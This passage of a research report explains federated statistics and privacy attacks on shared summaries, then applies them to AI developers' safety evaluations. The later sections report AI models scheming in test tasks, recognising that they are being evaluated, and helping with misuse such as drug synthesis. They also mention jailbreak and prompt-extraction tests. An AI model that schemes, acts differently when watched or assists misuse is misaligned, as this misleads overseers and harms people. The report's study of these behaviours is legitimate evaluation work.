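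This guarantee also depends on other assumptions. The regression model for the outcome must be correct and have the same coefficients at every site, so the method allows for differences in patient mix and missingness but not in effects. Some predictors must be fully recorded, and the standard errors must account for uncertainty in both the shared models and the way each site combines them. In one simulation, ignoring this uncertainty made standard errors about 20% too small, and 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. For linear regression, the procedure takes four rounds, compared with three when sites drop incomplete records and calculate robust standard errors.

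The researchers tested the borrowing in a simulated network where about half the sites had a more complicated pattern of missing data. The table gives the error in the model's intercept, whose true value was 1.

| Method | Bias in the intercept |
|---|---|
| Drop incomplete records | about 113% |
| Each site uses its own model | 26–28% |
| Sites combine two shared models | at most about 3% |

The test shows that the method works when its main assumption holds. The researchers gave the sites' own models the wrong form but made sure that the shared models included a correct one for each pattern. In another simulation, none of the models was likely to be correct. With 30 sites, the typical error was lowest, at about 0.22, when sites borrowed two models. It rose to about 0.32 with nine because the additional models made similar predictions, which made the best combination unstable. When missingness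 did not depend on the outcome, including the outcome in the weighting model caused a bias of about 11%, while dropping records caused almost none.

The real application could not show whether borrowing helps, because so few values were missing that the choice of method made almost no difference. It covered 1,948 patients with infections of the lining around the lungs, from 23 centres in the United States and Britain and five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Albumin, a blood protein, was missing for about 14% of patients at the 23 centres and 2% at the Johns Hopkins hospitals. Low albumin was associated with higher odds of death within 90 days, with an odds ratio of 1.83 when the researchers dropped incomplete records and 1.85 with either kind of weighting.

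## What shared summaries reveal and what protection costs

Federated methods keep patient records inside the hospital, but each site calculates its summaries from those records, and a recipient can sometimes use the summaries to infer what the records contain. The risk depends on how many patients each number covers and how many numbers the recipient gets. Sites can reduce it by hiding small counts, letting the coordinator see only totals, or adding noise. These defences protect one patient among thousands much better than one site among five.

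### Working back to a record

In logistic regression, a site's score vector is the sum of $x_i(y_i-p_i)$ over its patients. If there is only one patient, the vector exposes the whole record. Take a 62-year-old with diabetes who had the event, in a model with a baseline, age and diabetes. When all the coefficients are zero, the predicted probability is 50% and the score is

$$(1,\;62,\;1)\times(1-0.5)=(0.5,\;31,\;0.5).$$

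The first entry is positive only if the patient had the event. Dividing the vector by that entry recovers 1, 62 and 1. This works for any coefficients because the probability cancels.

Summaries from large hospitals can also expose patients with rare characteristics. Suppose one of 10,000 patients has a rare diagnosis that the model includes as a predictor. Everyone else has a zero for it, so that entry of the score is this patient's $y-p$, and its sign reveals the outcome. The matching row of the information matrix is $p(1-p)$ times the patient's predictors, so dividing the row by its diagonal entry gives the patient's other predictors. *Privacy-preserving logistic regression with secret sharing* (Ghavamipour, Turkmen and Jiang, 2022) warns that GLORE, the hospital version of Newton's method, can leak sensitive data through its information matrix and other summaries.

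The exact summaries for linear models can also leak patient information. Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo (2026), in *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, give an example from a children's hospital whose cardiology clinic had tested three patients for COVID-19. From three yes-or-no variables (positive result, male, drive-through test), the clinic would send a three-by-three table of sums, $X^\top X$, with 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The diagonal shows one positive test, one male patient and no drive-through tests. The zero between the first two variables shows that the male patient did not test positive, so anyone who knows the boy can learn his result from the table. About a quarter of the sites in this data set had four patients or fewer.

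Two totals that look harmless separately can expose a patient if they differ by one person. If a hospital reports 12 cases among 250 patients one week and 13 among 251 the next, anyone who knows who joined in between learns that person's diagnosis. Likewise, subtracting two versions of $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ recovers the person's predictors and outcome. A site can expose a patient this way by accident when it repeats an analysis after the patient withdraws.

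### More equations every round

Suppose a site has three patients, none of whom had the event, and the model contains a baseline and age. In the first round, with both coefficients at zero, the coordinator can work out the number of patients, the sum of their ages and the sum of the squared ages. If these are 3, 156 and 8,456, only two sets of whole-number ages fit: 40, 50 and 66, or 38, 54 and 64. Suppose the coordinator next proposes log odds of −3 plus 0.04 per year of age. The first entry of the score is then −0.8777 for the first set and −0.8787 for the second, so the coordinator can tell which set is correct and learns all three ages.

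With nine predictors, a site sends 65 numbers per round, or 390 in six rounds. Each patient has ten unknown values (nine predictors and the outcome), so by counting equations alone, 390 numbers could determine the records of up to 39 patients. The practical limit may be lower, because the coefficients barely change in the last rounds and the site sends almost the same numbers again, or higher, because yes-or-no predictors have only two possible values.

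### Finding one person in a genetic study

A recipient with enough summary statistics can detect one person's presence in a group of a thousand. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, using allele frequencies, the shares of a group's DNA that carry a particular variant. Genetic studies used to publish these frequencies freely for hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome.

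At position $j$, a person's own frequency $Y_j$ is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many copies of the variant they have. Homer and colleagues compared it with the frequency $M_j$ in the pooled DNA and the frequency $R_j$ in a reference population of similar ancestry:

$$D_j=|Y_j-R_j|-|Y_j-M_j|.$$

A positive value means the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. If someone has two copies and the frequency is 30.1% in their pool and 30% in the reference population, $D_j$ is only 0.001. But a member shifts the pool slightly towards their own genotype at every position, and these small shifts add up. With $s$ independent positions and $N$ people in the pool, the test statistic is roughly $\sqrt{s/N}$. For 50,000 positions and 1,000 people, that is about 7, far beyond what chance would produce.

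The researchers tested this on laboratory mixtures of DNA from known people and on simulated pools of 10 to 1,000 people. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor without a false positive. They did not run the test on published study tables, but these contain the same kind of numbers without the measurement noise of a laboratory mixture. The researchers concluded that such tables do not hide who took part. An attacker needs the person's genotype, although in the two-person mixtures a parent's genotype was enough to flag the child. Membership is sensitive because the group may consist entirely of people with the disease under study.

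The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed these data from public access in August 2008, calling the step preemptive (NIH, 2008). *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (NIH, 2018) acknowledges that journals continued to publish such results in the meantime. A decade after the original warning, NIH reopened public access to the results of most studies it funds, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH reopens genomic database after investigating privacy concerns raised 10 years ago*.

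A regression with ten coefficients gives an attacker far fewer numbers, so the same test would have little power against it. This does not guarantee protection against other attacks. Luo, Islam and colleagues (2022), who present a lossless method for ranking hospitals in *dPQL*, say their summaries do not guarantee that no one can identify a patient or detect that a patient took part.

### Minimum cell sizes

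Many sites withhold any count below a threshold, such as 5 or 11. This hides small groups from everyone who receives the table, including the coordinator, but readers can sometimes calculate a hidden count from the other numbers. If a hospital reports 40 cases in total, with 22 and 15 in two of three age bands, the hidden third count is 3. To prevent this, the hospital must also hide a second count or the total. The rule also doesn't stop someone from subtracting one table with large counts from another, as with the 250 and 251 patients.

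Under such a rule, a developer with 2 failures in 520 trials would report only "fewer than 5", which covers observed rates from 0 to 0.8%.

### Secret sharing and secure aggregation

A coordinator who only needs a total doesn't have to see each site's number. In *additive secret sharing*, which Ghavamipour and colleagues use, each site splits its number into random shares that add up to it and gives each share to a different holder. The three hospitals from the first example, with 1, 0 and 3 cases, could do this with two-digit shares, keeping only the last two digits of every sum.

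| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 37 | 82 | 82 | 1 |
| Site B | 15 | 60 | 25 | 0 |
| Site C | 91 | 44 | 68 | 3 |
| Sum | 43 | 86 | 75 | 4 |

Each hospital draws two shares at random and chooses the third so that all three sum to its count. Each holder adds up one column and publishes only the result. The three column sums give the correct total of 4, and even two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about any hospital's count beyond what the total reveals. All three together could reconstruct every count, so the hospitals must choose holders who are unlikely to collude.

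*Supporting Regularized Logistic Regression Privately and Efficiently* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2016) applies a related scheme to Newton's method. Each site calculates its derivatives on its own records, splits them into shares and sends the shares to several independent computation centres. The centres can recover a site's derivatives only if a majority of them cooperate. But after each round, every site receives the new coefficients, which depend on every site's data.

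Ghavamipour and colleagues go further and split the records themselves into secret shares, so that no site has to calculate derivatives. This requires more communication, because holders can add shares on their own but must exchange messages to multiply them. To reduce the number of multiplications, one of their two protocols replaces the logistic curve with a polynomial of degree 3, 5 or 7, which makes it faster but less accurate.

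*Secure aggregation* refers to cryptographic methods that reveal only the total of the sites' contributions. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a version for training models across many devices. This version takes four exchanges of messages per training round and releases a sum only once enough participants have replied. Some of the work it requires grows with the square of the number of participants, which limits it to hundreds at a time. That is enough for most hospital networks and any likely group of developers.

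Hiding the separate contributions also hides warning signs. For example, the two hospitals with rates of 30% and 2.5% had opposing scores, a sign that the pooled rate described neither hospital.

The protection can also fail over several rounds. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) points out that the guarantee covers each round separately. If sites A, B and C have a total of 9 in one round, and A and B have a total of 5 in the next, then C contributed about 4, provided the contributions barely changed. Newton's method nearly meets this condition in its last rounds, when the coefficients have almost settled. The paper proposes controlling which participants take part together, so that the coordinator can at best isolate the sum of two participants' contributions. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) shows that a coordinator with data on how often each participant took part can work out who was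 in each round and then recover individual contributions from the sums.

Even without such an attack, the totals reveal information about a participant's data. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measured this leakage and found that it accumulates over rounds. The paper recommends aggregating less often, which favours methods with few rounds.

### Homomorphic encryption

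With homomorphic encryption, sites encrypt their summaries and the coordinator calculates with the encrypted numbers. Only someone with the key can read the result. If the coordinator holds that key, it can also decrypt each site's contribution, so the sites need to give the key to another party or split it among themselves. Once decrypted, the result reveals as much as it would have without encryption.

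Cryptographic methods handle addition relatively quickly, but more complex calculations are slow, and functions such as the logistic curve usually require polynomial approximations. Rahimian, Panny and Joshi (2026), in *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare*, write that many organisations cannot meet the computing requirements of these methods, and mention protected hardware as a faster alternative. According to Chen and colleagues, encryption is optional in the PDA programme, for networks whose rules require it.

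### Differential privacy

Cryptography protects the inputs to a calculation. *Differential privacy* limits what the output reveals, by adding random noise to it. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in one protected unit, such as a patient. A procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, and some procedures need none. With an epsilon of 0.1, changing one patient's record can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely. With an epsilon of 1 the factor is 2.7, and with 10 it is about 22,000, which is almost no limit.

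Rahimian and colleagues illustrate this with a heart patient who is considering joining a trial. An insurer that learned of the condition would raise the patient's premium by $600 to cover the added risk of a stroke. If the trial publishes its results with an epsilon of 1, the insurer can infer only enough from them to justify an increase of about $5. The guarantee covers only what the patient's own participation reveals. An insurer that already knows about the condition can still use the trial's general findings to raise the premium.

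The amount of noise depends on how far one unit can move the result. If each of $n$ patients has a value between 0 and 1, replacing one of them changes the average by at most $1/n$. The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution with scale

$$b=\frac{1}{n\varepsilon}.$$

Half of all noise draws lie within 0.7 times the scale, and 95% within 3 times. For 10,000 patients and an epsilon of 1, the scale is 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points. If 1% of the patients had the outcome, the ordinary standard error would be 0.1 percentage points, so the noise would hardly matter.

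This calculation assumes that the sites trust a coordinator to add the noise once. If each of five sites, with 2,000 patients apiece, adds its own noise before sending anything, the noise in the average is 2.2 times as large. The privacy guarantee also weakens with every release. In the simplest accounting the epsilons add up, so six rounds with an epsilon of 1 each have a total epsilon of 6.

### Noise in a mixed model

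Hanada and colleagues added noise to the one-shot summaries that reproduce the pooled analysis exactly for linear mixed models. They tested the method on 15,524 COVID-19 test records from 88 clinics of the same children's hospital. The outcome was the cycle threshold, a laboratory measure that is lower when a sample contains more virus. The predictors were age, sex, their interaction and drive-through testing. They repeated the analysis 10,000 times at each privacy level, with new noise each time.

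The paper labels these levels with a baseline value, but the actual epsilon is that value multiplied by twice the number of predictors. With four predictors, epsilon is eight times the baseline.

| Baseline | Epsilon | Median distance from pooled coefficients | Median inflation of standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.035 | 2.035 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.008 | 1.082 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.004 | 1.021 |
| 12 | 96 | 0.003 | 1.009 |
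| 16 | 128 | 0.002 | 1.005 |

At a baseline of 4, the standard errors were typically 8% larger than in the pooled analysis. At a baseline of 1, they doubled in the typical run. In at least a tenth of runs at that baseline, the estimates were useless, with standard errors more than 370,000 times too large.

At a baseline of 4, the loss of accuracy is small, but the formal privacy guarantee is very weak. An epsilon of 32 allows one patient's record to make a result up to 79 trillion times as likely. The standard proof for the researchers' noise formula also covers only epsilons below 1.

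The better evidence of protection is a simulation in which the researchers tried to reconstruct the records of a site with 2 to 20 patients from its noisy matrix. They often recovered the entire table when no noise was added, especially at the smallest sites, but almost never with a baseline of 8 or less. However, an attacker who can't recover the whole table might still learn one patient's test result, and other attacks might work better.

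The method also needs many sites, because the noise averages out across them. In simulations with 20 sites, most of which had ten patients or fewer, the reported standard errors averaged 49 times the actual spread of the estimates even at a baseline of 16. With 200 sites, they were accurate at a baseline of 8.

### Protecting a patient or protecting a site

The abstract of that paper describes the protection as site-level, but the definition in the text compares data sets that differ in one patient's record. The noise therefore makes it harder to learn about a patient, but leaves the clinic's overall results fairly visible. This suits most medical research, where hospitals owe confidentiality to their patients. A developer has less reason to worry about one evaluation trial among thousands. It often wants to protect its overall result, which record-level privacy leaves fairly visible.

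The nearest medical precedent is the PDA hospital ranking, in which each hospital sees only its own rank because hospitals may be reluctant to publicise their rankings. This access rule hides a hospital's rank from the other hospitals but not from the coordinator. It also conflicts with another PDA principle, that participants should make summary statistics and results transparent to one another.

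The secrecy rule affects which statistics the sites can calculate. Luo and colleagues tested dPQL on 38,517 COVID-19 patients at 929 hospitals, and five rounds gave the same mortality rates as the pooled analysis. The model estimates each hospital's effect on mortality. One comparison estimates how all the patients would have fared at each hospital, which requires every site to know every hospital's effect. The other compares the deaths expected among a hospital's own patients with those expected if the hospital were average. It requires only that hospital's own effect, so it suits a confidential ranking better.

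A rank also reveals more in a small group. A hospital told that it ranks 400th of 929 learns almost nothing about any particular competitor, while a developer told that it ranks first of five learns that the other four all did worse.

Differential privacy could in principle protect a developer's total as well, with the developer as the protected unit. Suppose five developers want to publish the average of their failure rates. One developer's rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so it can move the average by up to 0.2. With an epsilon of 1, the noise has a scale of

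$$b=\frac{1}{5\times 1}=0.2,$$

or 20 percentage points. If the true average is 0.1%, half of the published values would be off by more than 14 points, and many would be negative. More trials would not help, because the scale depends only on the number of developers. To reduce it to the 0.01 points that protect a patient among 10,000, the group would need 10,000 developers or an epsilon of 2,000.

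The developers could agree to count any rate above 1% as 1%. The noise would then have a scale of 0.2 percentage points, still twice the true average, and the cap would hide the developers with the worst results. No choice of noise avoids the conflict between privacy and accuracy, because a result that barely depends on any one of five developers cannot contain much information about the five together.

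Secure aggregation gives an exact total, but in a small group that total reveals a lot about individual counts. With two developers, each can subtract its own count and learn the other's exactly, however good the cryptography. If five developers run 1,000 trials each and see 2, 0, 7, 1 and 4 failures, the protocol reveals only the total of 14.

| Who compares notes | What they learn |
|---|---|
| A alone | B, C, D and E had 12 failures together |
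| A and B | C, D and E had 12 |
| A, B and D | C and E had 11 |
| A, B, D and E | C had 7 |

Four developers who collude always learn the fifth's count. Smaller coalitions learn the sum of the other developers' counts, which is an upper limit on each of those counts. If the total is zero, everyone learns that all five had no failures. Repeating the exercise can also reveal a developer's count. If C skips the next evaluation and the other four get similar results, the total falls to about 7, and anyone who knows that C was missing can estimate its earlier count from the drop.

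## What AI developers share about their evaluations

AI developers already tell each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, mostly by describing particular weaknesses, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Two developers have also tested each other's models and published the results. No public scheme appears to combine developers' results into a joint statistical estimate, so the protocols hospitals use would be new to this field.

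### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern". Weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Threats include the people who try to steal or manipulate a model and the methods they use. Capabilities of concern include skills useful for developing biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

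The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, lists security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols among the material members had exchanged. The Forum also used the information-sharing agreement to develop evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum credits the exchange with helping members make their models safer but gives no figures.

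In one respect, these companies share more than hospitals do, since a jailbreak repository can contain the actual prompts. But it lacks the number of attempts each developer made, which an estimator needs. Suppose two developers each contribute 30 working jailbreaks. If one found them in 1,000 attempts and the other in 100,000, their failure rates are 3% and 0.03%, but the repository shows 30 jailbreaks from each. A third developer that made 5,000 attempts without success has no jailbreak to contribute, although its result would matter as much to a joint estimate as the result from a hospital with no cases.

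The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information members share. These include informing safety evaluations and advancing safety research, so they would probably allow members to calculate a joint failure rate. Members would still have to decide whether the agreement covers clean test results.

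Recipients may also use shared material, such as jailbreaks, to generate training data that corrects known safety gaps. This is a sensible use, but once a model has trained on a set of prompts, its failure rate on them no longer indicates how it would respond to new ones. Developers would therefore need to keep the evaluation items for a joint estimate separate from those they share for safety training.

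The brief also distinguishes information sharing, which is voluntary, continuous and mutual, from incident reporting. An incident report is a formal notice to an authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets a set threshold. The Forum considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses and early warnings, which would include most test failures. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. A developer's lawyers would presumably ask about this before the developer sent a coordinator even a count of failures.

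Vague definitions are another problem. The Forum notes that companies' reports will not be comparable if each company decides for itself what counts as an incident. Developers' counts of failures would have the same problem.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results in August, and OpenAI called the joint exercise the first major one of its kind between developers. Neither company had to hand over its test data, because each could run its tests on the other's models.

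OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. The tested models therefore had weaker safeguards than ordinary users would encounter.

| Test | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
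| Protecting a password | Prompts try to extract a secret from the model's instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Conflicting instructions | Replayed conversations push the model to break its instructions | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaks | 60 prohibited questions, each with about 20 variations | o3, o4-mini and the Claude models resisted most attacks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were weaker |
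| Factual questions | The model answers without searching the web | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 tasks tempt the model to break rules or lie, with 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

OpenAI cautioned against treating these results as a ranking, partly because it knew its own models better than Anthropic's. Its testers had also found the conversations for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking particular models, then replayed them on others that might have different weaknesses. They had developed almost all the scheming tasks using OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Such choices can make the models used to develop a test look worse than the rest. OpenAI still found that the two companies' models schemed at almost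 the same rate.

Making a comparison fair sometimes made the test less realistic. In one test, the model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away answers. OpenAI's models accept separate instructions from the business that uses them, and with these o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude has no matching feature, so OpenAI left these instructions out of the comparison. The comparison scores for OpenAI's models therefore understate how well they resist giving away answers when a business uses the feature.

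On the jailbreak test, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 initially scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI's researchers concluded that errors by the automated grader explained most of the gap. The grader often failed to recognise a refusal that redirected the user politely, and the Claude models gave such refusals more often. If the companies had exchanged only failure counts, nobody could have discovered the mistake from them.

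The scheming results are less precise than the number of runs suggests, because the runs cover only 13 tasks. OpenAI calculated a rate for each task from 100 runs, then averaged the rates. Suppose a model schemes in every run of one task and never in the other twelve. Its average is 7.7%, and more runs of the same tasks would not change it. But if the 13 tasks are a random sample of the situations that matter, the standard error is also 7.7 percentage points. Because a few tasks could dominate the average, OpenAI also reported how many tasks had a rate of zero, below 5% and below 50%. Some models also detected that they were being tested, which may have changed their behaviour.

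OpenAI stressed that it was studying what models might attempt under pressure and not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

Anthropic's half of the exercise covered sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage, self-preservation and help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

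o4-mini resisted most of OpenAI's jailbreaks but was among the weaker models in Anthropic's misuse tests. Both results can hold because a model can resist elaborate tricks and still comply with a harmful request that uses none. However, a single failure rate for o4-mini across both sets would depend on how many items each company included. The news site VentureBeat summarised the findings as reasoning models resisting jailbreaks and general chat models being open to misuse, which fits o4-mini's results in OpenAI's tests but not in Anthropic's.

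### Shared tools and outside reviews

OpenAI found the exercise fairly easy to run but wrote that standard testing software would make future exercises easier. Anthropic has since released such software. Its *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built on Petri to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. It wanted more realistic tests because models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

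Like the common data models of clinical networks, shared software makes results easier to compare without requiring anyone to disclose them. Developers that use the same tool can still choose different scenarios and graders, so their failure rates may not measure the same thing.

Developers also show their work to outside reviewers. In October 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The same month, METR described its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model with public weights. In such a review, one developer gives information to one reviewer, and competitors see only what the reviewer publishes.

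Outside audits may become more common. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord of voluntary commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls. An auditor working for several developers could see results that they would not show each other, and might be well placed to coordinate a joint estimate.

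### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

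Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, it did not appear to have launched.

The Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remain unclear (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation currently does such testing.

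This choice would largely determine whether a joint estimate needs a federated method. If the Authority ran the same tests on every model, it would hold all the results and could analyse them in one place. If it only set standards and certified auditors, the results would stay with the developers and their auditors. The Authority could then coordinate a federated estimate and define the items, graders and summaries that each participant must use. The published accounts of the plan do not mention a joint estimate.

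The companies also disagree with others about who should supervise the Authority and who should take part. They first wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. FINRA, the model for the Authority, answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, so without government oversight the Authority would lack a central part of that model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that such design choices would decide whether a regulator of this kind could work. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

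Some developers object to the founders' role. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta and Cohere stay out, an estimate from the Authority's members would describe only the developers that chose to join, which may have safer models than the rest.

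### Why developers withhold results

Publishing the details of a safety test can cause harm. A question that tests whether a model can help make a dangerous virus may contain hazardous information, and publishing a successful jailbreak shows others how to repeat it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore suggests different audiences for different parts of a biological evaluation.

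| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general method, models tested, example tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks, including other developers | Full descriptions of threats, detailed methods, detailed analysis of results, techniques that enhance the model's abilities |
| Those directly responsible, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

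Under this scheme, a model's overall accuracy on a benchmark would usually be public. A table of failures by type of threat would probably go only to trusted networks, and the evaluation items would often stay private. Summaries for a joint estimate therefore fit the scheme better than full transcripts.

Developers also keep test items private to keep them useful. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer them correctly without being any safer on new questions. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold details, because a detailed report can reveal how a company trained a model or got the best performance out of it. The Forum's experts disagreed about how much to publish on methods for getting the best performance.

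The right audience can also depend on the result. The Forum advises against publicly naming a model with an exploitable weakness if this would significantly increase the risk of biological harm. It suggests that developers share the weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Withholding these results is reasonable for security, but it makes the published results look too good.

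In the earlier example, five developers ran 1,000 trials each and saw 2, 0, 7, 1 and 4 failures, for a combined failure rate of 0.28%. If the developer with seven failures withholds its result, the combined rate falls to 0.18%. Dropping incomplete hospital records can cause the same kind of bias. Secure aggregation could help because it would include the seven failures in the total without showing which developer they came from, unless the other four compared their counts.

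### Competition law

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, because companies that know each other's prices, costs or plans can coordinate without a formal agreement. Failure rates could also be commercially sensitive, since customers may choose a model partly for its safety, and results from an unreleased model could reveal how close it is to launch. The Forum reports that its information-sharing arrangements ensure antitrust compliance but does not explain how.

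American regulators once set numerical limits for a similar problem in health care. In policy statements from 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge hospitals for exchanging price and wage information through a third party if the exchange met certain conditions. The data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine data from at least five hospitals, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and it had to be impossible for recipients to identify any one hospital's figures. Both agencies withdrew the statements in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer gives the same assurance.

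The old rule still shows how regulators have thought about small groups. Five developers with equal numbers of trials would each supply 20% of the total, within the limit. If one ran twice as many trials as each of the others, it would supply a third and exceed the limit. The three-month delay would be awkward for AI because a developer might have replaced the model by then.

How developers use a joint estimate could raise more legal questions than the exchange itself. If they agreed to delay any model whose failure rate exceeded some threshold, competitors would be jointly restricting what they sell. This might be good for safety, but it is also the kind of agreement that can lead to cartel charges. Having an independent body set the threshold might reduce the concern, though perhaps not if the developers controlled that body.

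### The case for disclosure

Secrecy makes safety claims hard to check. The Forum acknowledges that fuller reports let other researchers repeat a study, compare methods and judge whether its results are credible. In June 2025, METR published its views on what companies should share about risks from their models. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, argued in September 2026 that evidence about risk should be transparent.

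Some experts the Forum consulted want developers to disclose more about their tests when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, publishing the tests reveals less that an attacker could use. Outsiders also have more reason to examine the tests, since they may have been too weak to reveal the ability. Five developers that jointly reported zero failures would be making this kind of claim, and the total alone would not show how hard each had tried to make its model fail.

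Developers could publish their methods and example items alongside a joint estimate while keeping their individual counts secret. They could also let an outside reviewer read a sample of each developer's transcripts. OpenAI's researchers found their grader's errors by reading responses, and a reviewer could look for such errors at all five developers without showing any of them a competitor's data.

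## Applying the estimators to evaluation results

When these methods are applied to AI evaluations, each developer is a site, each trial is a record and each failure is an outcome. The predictors can include the type of harm, the language of the prompt and the presence of a safeguard.

A patient belongs to one hospital, but an evaluation trial combines a model with an evaluation item, and either can appear at several developers. A joint estimate therefore measures different things depending on which of the two the developers share.

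### Shared models and shared items

Several organisations can test one model, each with its own private items, as when OpenAI's o4-mini went through both companies' tests in 2025. Adding the counts gives the model's failure rate over all the items, with each organisation's rate weighted by its number of trials. Suppose one organisation runs 9,000 trials on cyberattacks and sees 9 failures, and another runs 1,000 on biological weapons and sees 20. The pooled rate is 0.29%, but it would be 1.05% if the two kinds of harm counted equally. The estimand is therefore the model's failure rate for a particular mix of items, and the participants should agree on the mix before they see the results.

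Alternatively, several models can be run on the same test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is building a facility for this, which it launched in July with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit unreleased datasets, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the same data with the same metrics. Analysts can then estimate each model's failure rate on those items and the differences between models. NIST doesn't need a federated method because it holds all the results. If developers ran a common test themselves, they could send their counts to a coordinator.

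Most developers test their own models on their own items. Suppose A's model fails on 1% of A's items and B's model fails on 3% of B's. B's model may be less safe, or B may have written harder items. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing that *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies to language models, makes the problem precise. Written for failures, it is

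$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=a_m+d_i,$$

where $a_m$ is the tendency of model $m$ to fail and $d_i$ is the tendency of item $i$ to cause failures. If only A's model has seen A's items, the coordinator can add 1 to $a_A$ and subtract 1 from $d_i$ for each of those items without changing any predicted failure rate. More trials would not help, because both explanations predict exactly the same results.

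Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The overlap in benchmarks between models connected the data, so only one arbitrary shift remained, which they removed by setting one benchmark's difficulty to zero. If five developers' results had no overlap, each developer would have its own shift, and fixing one would leave the other four.

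Developers can create an overlap by running some common items on all their models. Or they can keep every item private and run one public model on all their test sets. Suppose they do this and get the following failure rates.

| | A's items | B's items |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model | 1% | 3% |
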